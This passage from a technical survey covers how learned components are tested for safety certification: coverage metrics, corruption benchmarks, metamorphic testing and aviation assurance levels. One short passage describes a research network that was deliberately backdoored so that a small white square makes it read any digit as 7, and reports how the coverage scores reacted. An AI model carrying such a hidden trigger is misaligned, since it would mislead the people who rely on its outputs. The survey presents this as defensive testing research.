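The literature is divided on how much of the method still applies to learned components. Salay and colleagues count boundary-value analysis among the techniques that apply unchanged, because it treats the component as a closed box. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a network that detects airport signs and calls conventional equivalence-class testing "not practical" for learned components. Both positions are defensible. If a network is required to recognise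 signs 10 to 30 pixels high, testers can and should try signs of 10 and 30 pixels. But they can't assume, as they could with conventional software, that a sign of 20 pixels will then work, or that errors cluster at the borders.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also points out that no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space. The airport-sign network takes colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per colour, so the number of possible images has 118,370 digits. Conventional software can also have too many possible inputs to test them all. A hand-written function with two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion input combinations, but testers use the code to group them into a few classes.

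### Human labels as the oracle

For most images, the only available oracle is a person who marks what is in them. This makes tests expensive, and the person can be wrong. Someone also has to decide how closely the network's output must match the person's marks. Dmitriev and colleagues counted a sign as detected if the network named the right type and its box overlapped the reference box by more than 50 per cent.

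They avoided most of the manual labelling by taking images from a flight simulator, which supplies each sign's position. But they found that the two most common causes of failed tests were an error in the simulator setup, which put the reference boxes slightly in the wrong place, and a lack of training images for a particular condition. The setup error made the oracle wrong, so retraining the network without fixing it would have taught the network the same error. Metamorphic tests, which compare a network's outputs for related inputs, reduce the need for labels.

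### Tracing and retraining

When the door test at 50 fails, a programmer can find and correct the faulty line. A failed image test leads to no such line, because every weight in the network contributes to many answers and nobody can say which requirement a given weight implements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report for EASA that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper goes too far in also calling the output non-deterministic. A network with frozen weights should give the same answer to the same image on the same computer, so testers can repeat a test.

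Traceability also lets engineers identify what to retest after a change. If the railway raises its limit to 6 km/h, the programmer changes one number, and the links show which tests need new values. The test results for the brakes remain valid because that code did not change.

Retraining can alter weights throughout the network. Salay and colleagues point out that training can settle on any of several solutions, so it may end in a different result even with the same data, which makes earlier safety assessments hard to reuse. They argue this from the way training works and do not measure it. An improved score can hide new failures. In an invented example, an old version of a detector misses 200 pedestrians in 10,000 test images, and a retrained version misses only 150. The new version may have fixed 110 of the old misses and added 60 new ones, which could all be children.

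Engineers therefore have to rerun the whole image set after retraining and compare the results image by image. This takes little effort because the images are already labeled. Engineers cannot exactly repeat tests on a track or a public road, and the old results are for a network that the car no longer uses.

### What conventional tests still cover

A learned component also contains a lot of ordinary software with ordinary requirements. Testers can find mistakes in the code that multiplies and adds by comparing its results with hand-calculated ones. They can also test against definite time limits. The SMIRK detector must process at least 10 images a second and the airport-sign network must finish each image within 100 milliseconds, so one late answer on the target computer counts as a failure.

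Data interfaces need the same attention. Suppose the camera sends colours in the order red, green, blue, but the network takes its input in the order blue, green, red. The program will run normally, but the network will receive red signs as blue. A test image with one known red square would expose the error in seconds, but a test set of stored photographs would not, because it bypasses the camera.

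Fault injection works on networks too. Salay and colleagues mention breaking connections in a network or changing its weights at random. In the usual 32-bit format, a single flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Engineers can flip such a bit deliberately and check that a memory test detects the change before the network uses the damaged weight.

They also have to check that the network on the target computer still matches the one they trained. Target computers often store weights with fewer digits to save time and memory. In a back-to-back test, engineers run the same images through both versions and compare every score:

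$$\left|z_k^{\text{target}}(x) - z_k^{\text{trained}}(x)\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every score } k,$$

where $x$ is the image and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted difference. They should compare the final decisions as well. If the trained network gives "pedestrian" a score of 2.00 and "clear road" 1.99, a rounding error of 0.02 can reverse the answer. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers can judge this agreement only after they have built the network into the wider system or software, because tests of individual parts cannot establish it.

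Back-to-back tests use the trained network's output as the expected output, so engineers can run them on millions of images without human labels. However, a faithful copy of a bad network will also pass these tests.

### Stretching the existing process

Existing aviation rules might cover learned components without a new process, at least where a failure would do little harm. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, argue that a network with frozen weights can already meet every DO-178C objective that applies at level D. They keep the high-level requirements in ordinary text and treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, since programmers can convert its arithmetic directly into code. Nobody can trace the weights to the text or show that tests cover them, but DO-178C requires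 neither at level D because its objectives for low-level requirements start at level C. Hardware tests and version control do not change.

Dmitriev and colleagues tried this approach on the airport-sign network. The hypothetical system reads signs aloud to a pilot, who can also see them. It must find at least 95 per cent of signs in normal light and clear visibility, a threshold the team chose arbitrarily. They trained and tested the network on 500 simulator images, with 30 per cent set aside for testing, and also tested it on about 50 real frames from videos filmed in cockpits. They ran all the tests on a PC. The network's final score was above 99 per cent, but this is weaker evidence than a single run on fresh images would have been, because the team had repeatedly corrected the data and retrained the network after failed tests.

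Their robustness tests added darkness, poor visibility and objects that had writing on them but were not signs. In poor visibility, the network passed if it found the sign or reported nothing. With objects that were not signs, it passed only if it reported nothing. A network that never reported anything would therefore have passed every robustness test, though it would have failed the tests in clear weather. These criteria are tolerable for a system that only assists a pilot in good visibility, but meeting them is no evidence that the network can read signs in fog.

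For level C, *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev et al., 2022) proposes adding a second network and comparing the outputs of the two. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues built such a system in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023). The networks have different designs, and different people programmed them in different languages and trained them on images from different simulators. A monitor marks the output as invalid if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if their bounding boxes overlap too little.

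The team also traced data instead of weights. They tagged each image with the requirements it served, and from the tags they could count, for example, 228 images in fair weather, 96 in fog and 48 in snow. Of the 23 additional objectives they examined for level C, they counted 14 as met directly and 4 as met by testing the network model without the target computer. They justified the other 5, which included tracing low-level requirements and covering those requirements with tests, by using two networks and a monitor.

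That justification depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake, because a monitor that compares them cannot detect a sign both have missed. The team set the minimum overlap (the shared area of the two boxes divided by their combined area) at 0.32 so that the system would give an output at least 95 per cent of the time, and did not base it on how large an error would be dangerous.

Regulators may also reject the reasoning behind the design, which lets each network count as level D within a level C system. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow such a reduction merely because a learned component is part of a larger system, and expects the full rigour of the level assigned to it. The team itself assessed the system as meeting level C. It left for future work a version that would help steer an aircraft taxiing without a pilot, which would need level A or B.

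## Code coverage and neuron coverage

The ten tests of the train-door function would miss a leftover debugging line that releases the doors at a reading of 777. Measuring structural coverage would expose it. Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements, decisions or conditions that a set of tests has exercised. A tool records which lines run during the tests and would show that this one never ran.

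If the tests never execute a line of code, either a requirement lacks a test and the testers write one, or the line has no requirement behind it and the developers must justify or remove it. Coverage does not reveal missing code. If the programmer forgot to check for negative readings, the tests could still execute every line, and only a test with a negative reading would fail. Testers therefore derive tests from the requirements first and measure coverage afterwards.

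### Statement, decision and condition coverage

Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran at least once during testing. Decision coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occurred, so full coverage requires every "if" to come out both true and false. When a decision combines several conditions, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same.

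Suppose the railway wants the doors to open if the train is at a platform or someone has pulled the emergency handle, but in either case only at 5 km/h or less. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give four tests that achieve full MC/DC for a decision of this form:

| Test | At a platform | Handle pulled | 5 km/h or less | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Hold |
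| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Release |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Hold |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Release |

Tests 1 and 2 alone achieve full decision coverage, and between them every condition takes both values. But a faulty program that checked only the speed would pass both tests, and would open the doors whenever the train moved slowly between stations. Test 3 catches this fault. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the platform, tests 3 and 4 only in the handle, and tests 1 and 4 only in the speed. As conditions are added, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the minimum number of tests for MC/DC. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough for MC/DC.

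DO-178C asks for statement coverage at level C, adds decision coverage at level B, and adds MC/DC at level A.

### Full coverage from one input

A neural network runs the same few instructions for every neuron, a unit that computes one weighted sum. The only "if" in those instructions replaces a negative sum with zero.

Sun and colleagues use a tiny network whose first layer has three neurons, which compute the sums $4x_1 + x_2$, $-2x_2$ and $-x_1 + x_2$ from the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. For the input (0, 1), the sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the second neuron outputs zero and the other two are active. This one input exercises every statement and both outcomes of the "if". MC/DC is also complete, because the "if" has only one condition.

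The test reveals almost nothing about the weights. Because $x_1$ was zero, changing the weight of 4 to −4,000 would not alter any output of this test. A network with random, untrained weights would also get full coverage from practically any photograph. Coverage can't show whether anyone has tested what the network learned, but it is still worth measuring on the program that runs the network, where it can expose a forgotten debugging branch in the code that resizes images.

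### Measures that count neurons

Researchers have therefore looked for something inside the network to count in place of lines. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in 2017, together with a testing tool called DeepXplore. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\left|\{\,n \in N : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\right|}{|N|},$$

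where $T$ is the test set, $N$ is the set of neurons and $a_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. It resembles statement coverage, with neurons in place of statements. It is also easy to satisfy. The network in Sun and colleagues' example has six neurons in its two hidden layers, and the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) together switch on all six.

K-multisection coverage makes finer distinctions. Engineers first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron. They divide that range into $k$ equal sections $S_{n,1}, \dots, S_{n,k}$ and count the sections that the tests reach:

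$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T) = \frac{1}{k\,|N|}\sum_{n \in N} \left|\{\,i : a_n(x) \in S_{n,i} \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\right|.$$

With $k = 1{,}000$, a neuron that has only ever been slightly active contributes very little to the score.

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC itself. In their sign-sign coverage, a neuron plays the part of a condition and a neuron in the next layer plays the part of the decision. Let $s_n(x)$ be + if the neuron's sum is zero or more, and − if it is negative. Two inputs $x$ and $x'$ cover the pair $(i, j)$ if

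$$s_i(x) \neq s_i(x'), \qquad s_h(x) = s_h(x') \text{ for every other neuron } h \text{ in } i\text{'s layer}, \qquad s_j(x) \neq s_j(x').$$

The score is the share of all such pairs that the tests cover. Covering a pair is meant to show that neuron $i$ independently affects neuron $j$, as the platform affects the doors.

However, a neuron can keep its sign while its value changes a lot, which a true-or-false condition cannot do. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a neuron in the second layer computes $2h_1 - 7h_2 + h_3$, where $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the outputs of the first layer. For the input (0.1, 0), the first layer's outputs are 0.4, 0 and 0, and the sum is 0.8. For (0, −1), they are 0, 2 and 0, and the sum is −14. Only the first neuron has changed sign, so under the definition it counts as the cause of the sum's change of sign. But switching off the first neuron alone would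 have lowered the sum only to 0, which still counts as positive. The drop to −14 came from the second neuron, which rose from 0 to 2. Sun and colleagues define three further measures that take changes of value into account.

Surprise adequacy compares a test input with the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo, who proposed it in 2019, record the outputs of a chosen layer as a list of numbers $\alpha(x)$, the activation trace. One version uses the training images of the class that the network predicts for $x$ to estimate how common such traces are, as a density $\hat f$. The other version uses distances:

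$$\mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat f\big(\alpha(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert \alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b) \rVert}.$$

Here $x_a$ is the training image with the trace closest to that of $x$ among images of the predicted class, and $x_b$ is the closest training image to $x_a$ from any other class. A high value means the network responds to the input in a way it rarely or never did to training data. To calculate surprise coverage, engineers choose a lower and an upper bound for this value, divide the interval between them into sections, and find the share of sections that contain at least one test input. Coverage is high when the tests range from very familiar inputs to very unfamiliar ones.

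### Different scores for the same tests

These measures can give very different scores for the same test set. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, applied most of them to LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, using the standard 10,000 test images.

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | Neurons with an output above 0 | 96.1% |
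| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Neurons with an output above 0.75 | 67.1% |
| K-multisection, 10 sections | Sections of each neuron's training range | 90.7% |
| K-multisection, 1,000 sections | The same, in finer sections | 59.1% |
| Top-10 coverage | Neurons that were among the ten most active in their layer | 82.4% |
| Strong activation coverage | Neurons that exceeded their training range | 1.2% |
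| Boundary coverage | Regions above and below each training range | 0.6% |
| Sign-sign coverage | Pairs in adjacent layers (here groups of neurons) | 10.6% |

The low scores for boundary and strong activation coverage are expected because the test images closely resemble the training images. Changing the threshold or number of sections changes the score by about 30 percentage points, and no theory determines which value to use. An assessor can therefore learn little from a supplier's report of "96 per cent neuron coverage", even if the report includes the threshold.

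Neuron coverage also stops rising early. On LeNet-5, 1,000 of the 10,000 test images were enough to reach the same coverage as the full set. In another experiment, Usman and colleagues gave a digit-reading network 800 images of a single digit, and neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 was already 100 per cent. Sign-sign coverage, by contrast, stayed at 0 per cent even when the 800 images included all ten digits. A pedestrian detector's test set could also reach full neuron coverage without any night images, so testers have to count the operating conditions in it separately.

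### Coverage and the robustness of the network

If high coverage indicates a well-tested and robust network, coverage and robustness should rise together. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this on 100 networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks on handwritten digits or small colour photographs, then produced 75 more by retraining each one separately on adversarial examples from each of three attack methods. They compared eight coverage measures with two kinds of robustness score, including CLEVER, which estimates how much an input must change before the network's answer can change. The work took more than 6,100 hours of graphics-processor time.

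Dong and colleagues compared neuron coverage with CLEVER scores using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of networks that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, if there are no ties, the two measures disagree on about 65 per cent of pairs. The relationship is weak, and it is negative, whereas higher coverage would have to go with higher CLEVER scores to indicate robustness. Strong activation coverage had a weak positive correlation with CLEVER on the colour photographs and no significant one on the digits.

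After retraining, networks whose enlarged test sets gained more coverage did not gain more robustness, and for top-k coverage on the photographs the relationship was negative. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because retraining can change a network so much that it is effectively a new one.

In their main comparison, Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every network trained on a given dataset. The result is therefore good evidence that a high coverage score does not mean a network is robust, but weaker evidence about whether a test set with higher coverage finds more failures in a particular network, which is what testers usually want to know.

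### Coverage and the power of the tests

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) found that adding images to a test set raised coverage whether or not the images were adversarial. Earlier researchers had added adversarial images, seen coverage rise, and concluded that coverage detects dangerous inputs, but they had also made the test set larger. Chen and colleagues started with 5,000 ordinary images and a k-multisection coverage of 58.5 per cent. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8 per cent, and adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5 per cent.

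They therefore built 500 test sets of equal size for each attack method and each of nine combinations of network and dataset. Each set had a random share of adversarial images, and they checked whether coverage rose with that share. For k-multisection coverage, the correlation was moderate or stronger in only one of 29 cases, and negative in 13.

Sign-sign coverage was too slow to compute for the full study, so it was tested only in a small side experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Test sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.54). This is a fairly strong effect, but it comes from one network and one attack.

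Surprise coverage did better. Its density version had at least a moderate positive correlation in five of the nine combinations, with values above 0.9 on the digits. But the result depended heavily on the upper bound on surprise, which engineers must choose without guidance. When Chen and colleagues lowered the bound to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, one correlation on the digits fell from 0.91 to 0.08, and one on the photographs from 0.71 to −0.86.

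The results on ordinary images matter at least as much to a safety engineer, because most of what a car's camera sees has not been tampered with. When the test sets contained only ordinary images, no measure correlated even moderately with the network's error rate. This is partly because many of the networks made few errors, so error rates hardly differed between test sets.

Code coverage is not a strong predictor of test effectiveness either. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which found a low to moderate correlation between the two after controlling for the size of the test suite. Code coverage is still useful because it shows definitively which lines never ran, so someone can investigate them. Neuron coverage is harder to use this way because a neuron that never activated may simply be superfluous.

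Judging coverage by adversarial images is also open to a reasonable objection. In conventional testing, one test that triggers a rare bug covers less code than a broad set of tests that finds nothing. A test set full of adversarial images might likewise deserve a low score because it neglects ordinary cases. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) make this argument about another study in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, but it also weakens the −0.54 result as evidence against sign-sign coverage. The argument does not support using coverage as evidence that the tests would have found the dangerous failures.

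### Neural Coverage and the order of the tests

The study that Kim and colleagues criticise is the one in which Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage in 2023. Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid arbitrary thresholds and to account for neurons that act together. Their measure adds up how much the neurons in each layer vary, alone and jointly, over the test set:

$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} \left|\operatorname{cov}(a_i, a_j)\right|,$$

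where $m_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$ and cov is the covariance of two neurons' outputs.

However, variation can fall when testers add tests. In Kim and colleagues' example, two inputs give a neuron the values +10 and −10, with a variance of 100. Adding two inputs with the values +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues addressed this by ignoring any input that does not raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the inputs. The score ends at 62.5 if the ±5 inputs come first, because all four are kept, and at 100 if the ±10 inputs come first, because the other two are discarded.

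Kim and colleagues measured the effect of input order by shuffling standard test sets 20 times. On one network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the lowest score was 10.42 per cent below the highest. On a network for smaller images, the gap was 0.84 per cent. A project that had to reach a minimum score could therefore pass or fail depending on the order of its image files. They also found that the last layer supplied more than 89 per cent of the total in every case, so the rest of the network has little effect on the score. The score also has no upper limit, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

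### Diversity, debugging and test generation

Defenders of these measures can point to uses that do not require a link with robustness, such as checking that the tests are varied. When Usman and colleagues replaced 800 images of one digit with 800 images of all ten, 11 of the 14 measures and settings they tried gave their highest score to the full range of digits. The network's accuracy stayed between about 96 and 97.5 per cent, so accuracy alone would not have shown that most digits were missing.

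Coverage can also help with debugging. Usman and colleagues' tool, DNNCov, counts how many tests activate each neuron and displays the counts as a coloured map. If no test activates a neuron, engineers can try to find inputs that do or consider removing it. On a small network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway centre line, ten-section coverage was only 62 per cent, compared with at least 85 per cent for the digit and photograph networks. Usman and colleagues suspect that the test images, which came from a simulator, did not exercise the network enough.

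Coverage scores may also change when test images trigger a flaw that was deliberately planted in the network. Usman and colleagues trained a network to read any digit as a 7 if the image had a small white square in one corner. As they added more images with the square to the test set, five of the 14 scores rose, four fell and the other five barely changed, so an engineer who didn't know about the square would not have known which score to trust.

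Most research has gone into using coverage to guide a search for new tests. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which a program alters an existing image, runs it through the network, and uses any gain in coverage to decide which images to alter next and how. Engineers can use the same signal to choose which images people should label first when they can't label them all. Kim and colleagues accept that Neural Coverage could help guide such searches, apart from its problem with order. But they also cite Harel and colleagues, who found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural images and even reduce the number of faults found. The failures a search finds are still useful, and engineers can examine each one without trusting the coverage score.

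Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers from a search that ran to April 2025 and still list the relationship between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) report in *ADEPT* that some measures are also hard to use because they have no public code or depend on broken software packages. Their framework runs neuron coverage and its variants, surprise adequacy and several newer measures through one set of commands. This makes the measures easier to compare, but Kao and colleagues do not test whether any of the scores predict failures.

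Another measure in ADEPT, the mutation score, is based on faults instead of neurons. Engineers damage copies of the network, or of the process that trains it, and calculate the share of damaged versions that the tests distinguish from the original. Kim and colleagues made 101 such versions of a network, and the standard test images exposed 44 of them. Images with slight hostile changes, too weak to alter the original network's answers, exposed 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such images would make a weaker test set than the standard one. Kim and colleagues would prefer to judge coverage measures against faults that developers have actually made, but no comprehensive collection of these exists yet.

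## Testing under natural changes in conditions

Testers can also start from road conditions rather than the network's internals. They list the conditions in which the system must work, alter or collect images for each, and measure how well the component performs.

### From the operational design domain to a table of scores

Testers take the list of conditions to test from the system's operational design domain (ODD). Fog and heavy rain belong on the list for a train, but not for a vehicle that never leaves a factory building. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) describe this step for a driverless regional train in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*. They consider the overall robustness of an AI system impractical to measure, but think testers can measure its resistance to a well-defined condition. Each condition gets a requirement that the component either meets or fails.

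The procedure has four steps:

1. List the conditions in the ODD and choose severity levels for each, in physical units where possible.
2. For each condition and level, alter existing images or record new ones in the real condition.
3. Run the component on them and enter the score, $P(c,s)$, in a table.
4. Compare every entry with the requirement, and add levels near the point where the score falls below it.

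Here is an invented result for a pedestrian detector that must find at least 90 per cent of pedestrians in every entry:

| Condition | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (visibility of 200, 100 and 50 m) | 97% | 93% | 81% |
| Rain (2, 10 and 30 mm an hour) | 97% | 95% | 91% |
| Dirt (5, 15 and 30% of the lens covered) | 96% | 88% | 69% |

As fog thickens, the detector starts to fail somewhere between 100 and 50 metres of visibility, so the testers would try 75 metres next. It also fails when dirt covers 15 per cent of the lens. Engineers could retrain the network, fit a lens washer, or exclude dense fog from the ODD. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, because the threshold's effect on the whole train's safety may be unclear. They want safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts to judge the results together.

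Testers also have to check how much of the ODD their data cover. They can tag each image with its conditions, as the team behind the airport-sign network did, and count the images for every entry in the table. Totals for single conditions do not show whether any of the foggy images were also dark. The results should list any entry with no images as untested. If nobody thought to list a condition, such as chains across driveways, the table will not show that images of it are missing.

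### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) turned this kind of test into a standard benchmark for image classifiers. Its ImageNet-C dataset consists of ImageNet photographs corrupted by a program. The main set has 15 types of corruption at five severity levels, giving 75 versions of each photograph. *BIRD* (2025) sorts the types into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression.

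The benchmark summarises the results as mean corruption error (mCE). For each type of corruption $c$, testers add up the shares of wrong answers over the severity levels and divide the total by that of a reference network:

$$\mathrm{CE}(c) = \frac{\sum_s \big(1 - P(c,s)\big)}{\sum_s \big(1 - P_{\mathrm{ref}}(c,s)\big)}.$$

The mCE is the average of $\mathrm{CE}(c)$ over all types of corruption. Each $\mathrm{CE}(c)$ is the network's errors divided by those of AlexNet, an early image network, so that a corruption that is hard for every network doesn't dominate the average. A score of 50 per cent means roughly half as many errors as AlexNet. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative corruption robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and the later ResNet networks.

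*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies the same formula to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. It uses 49 types of change. Of these, 42 have three severity levels and seven, such as flipping the image, are either on or off, giving 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine openly available models. The table shows six of them on 869 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice test, with Gemma-3-12B as the reference. The third column, calculated from the published accuracies, compares errors on unaltered images.

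| Model | Accuracy, unaltered images | Errors relative to Gemma, unaltered images | mCE | Largest drop in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 63% | 62.9% | 29.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 67% | 70.8% | 30.2 points |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 79% | 78.2% | 33.9 points |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 74% | 81.2% | 31.7 points |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 91% | 92.0% | 29.4 points |
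| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 100% | 100% | 32.1 points |

The third and fourth columns are close for all six models. Qwen3-VL-30B makes 63 per cent as many errors as Gemma on both damaged and undamaged images, so its good mCE is mostly a sign that it is more accurate in general. By contrast, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness on another benchmark, MMRobustBench. The correlation depends partly on whether researchers count all errors or only the extra errors that damage causes.

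An mCE also can't show whether a model is good enough for a particular use. It gives every type of corruption the same weight, however often a camera would encounter it, and averaging obscures how badly a model does in its worst settings. Qwen3-VL-30B has the best mCE in the table, yet its accuracy falls to 61.3 per cent in its worst setting. Saxena and colleagues recommend using mCE to rank models, and the largest drop and the share of severe failures to judge the risks of deployment.

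### Severity levels that mislead

Saxena and colleagues found that a network that copes with a severe disturbance may not cope with a mild one. Strong darkening lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by an average of 1.6 points, while the mildest level of glass blur, which shifts nearby pixels as textured glass would, lowered them by 8.1. Mild glass blur also did more harm than stronger glass blur. The researchers hypothesize that small local distortions disrupt the patches into which these models divide an image. Testers therefore have to try every level of severity, because a pass at the highest level does not guarantee a pass at a lower one.

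Severity levels are not comparable between conditions either. ImageNet-C has two successors, one with ten new corruptions and one with twelve that imitate effects in three-dimensional scenes, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). *Later Is Better* (2026) tested a small network, DeiT-S, on both at severity 5, using a method that reduces how much image data the network processes. In one setup, accuracy was 66.4 per cent with brownish noise and 15.5 per cent with bit errors. Severity 5 is only the highest level on each scale, so a requirement should specify something measurable, such as metres of visibility.

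A test set can also make a model look robust because its questions don't depend much on the images. Saxena and colleagues measured this by removing the images. Accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions. They then divided the drop caused by each corruption by the drop caused by removing the image:

$$\mathrm{RCE}_{c,s} = \frac{P_0 - P(c,s)}{P_0 - P_{\text{no image}}}.$$

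On MMBench, the strongest level of upsampling removed 65.6 per cent of the benefit of having an image. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored slightly better on average with damaged images than with intact ones, probably because it barely used the images.

### Metamorphic testing

Labelling new images for every condition is slow. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking a relation between two outputs. A tester takes an image $x$, adds fog to make $x'$, and runs the detector on both. If $D(x)$ is the set of pedestrians it finds in $x$, one useful relation is

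$$D(x) \subseteq D(x').$$

Adding fog to an image must not make the system miss a pedestrian it detected in the original. Nobody has to mark the pedestrians, so engineers can run this test on millions of unlabelled frames from a car's camera. Other tests require the output to change in a known way. If the tester mirrors the image, a pedestrian detected on the left should be detected on the right.

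When a valid relation fails, at least one of the two answers is wrong, though the test does not show which. The test also cannot detect an error that occurs in both answers, so a detector passes if it misses a child in clear weather and again in fog. Testers can catch these errors if they already have labels for the original images. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) treats changes to images and text as metamorphic relations, but reuses the original labels and counts how many answers are still correct, so the altered versions need no new labels.

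Both approaches fail if the change alters the right answer. In very dense fog, the pedestrian may no longer be visible, so a detector that reports nothing describes the image correctly. Similarly, if a question asks which object is on the left, flipping the picture horizontally reverses the right answer, but VLM-RobustBench still scores responses against the original one. Inverting the colours also changes the right answers to questions about colour. Part of the average drops of 6.9 points for horizontal flips and 10.1 points for inverted colours may therefore come from correct answers marked as wrong.

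Arif and colleagues tried to detect invalid images automatically using Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which estimates how far a set of images departs from the originals. Two sets of changes to a driving scene had the same total severity, but one had a KID of about 0.044 and looked plausible, while the other had a KID of 0.088 and probably did not. After looking at examples, they put the KID limit for valid images in this dataset at roughly 0.06. On a dataset of small photographs, however, a recognisable image and an unrecognisable one had the same KID. People therefore still need to inspect images, though KID can help them choose which ones.

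A safety tester should keep images too damaged to show the object and change the expected output to a refusal, because a car can drive into fog that hides everything. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the top severity level of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object, which is reasonable in a study of object recognition.

### Reworded questions

Testers can apply the same method to language models by changing the wording of a question, adding typos or inserting irrelevant details. Suppose a patient with a sprained ankle asks a medical assistant which painkiller to take. The recommendation should not change if the tester uses simpler words or adds that the patient came to the clinic in a blue car. If the tester adds that the patient takes a blood thinner, the right answer may change, because some common painkillers increase the risk of bleeding. A programmer might consider both additions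 irrelevant, so someone with medical knowledge has to check them.

Arif and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language network, on 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora. The network had to decide whether the questions in each pair meant the same thing, and was right about 91.2 per cent of the unaltered pairs. The team replaced words with synonyms, added typing errors, and changed contractions and punctuation. The severity level was the number of edits, from one to five. These levels are easy to reproduce, but one wrong synonym can change a question's meaning more than five missing commas. The team used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to estimate whether altered questions were still valid.

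### Robot arms and LIBERO-Plus

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into arm movements. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for these models. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the tasks in seven ways: it moves the camera, changes the arm's starting position, rewords the instruction, changes the lighting, changes the background, degrades the image with effects such as blur, and adds or moves objects. Some variations double the camera's distance from the scene or turn the camera by up to 10 degrees.

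The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of their ten models completed.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting position | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| The same, without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
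| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

All four models completed at least 94 per cent of the unchanged tasks, so the standard test barely distinguishes them. When the camera position changed, their scores ranged from 4.3 to 59.7 per cent. For the published benchmark of 10,030 variants, Fei and colleagues removed variants that all or most models had solved. The benchmark's scores can therefore be used to compare models, but not to estimate how often a robot would fail in a factory.

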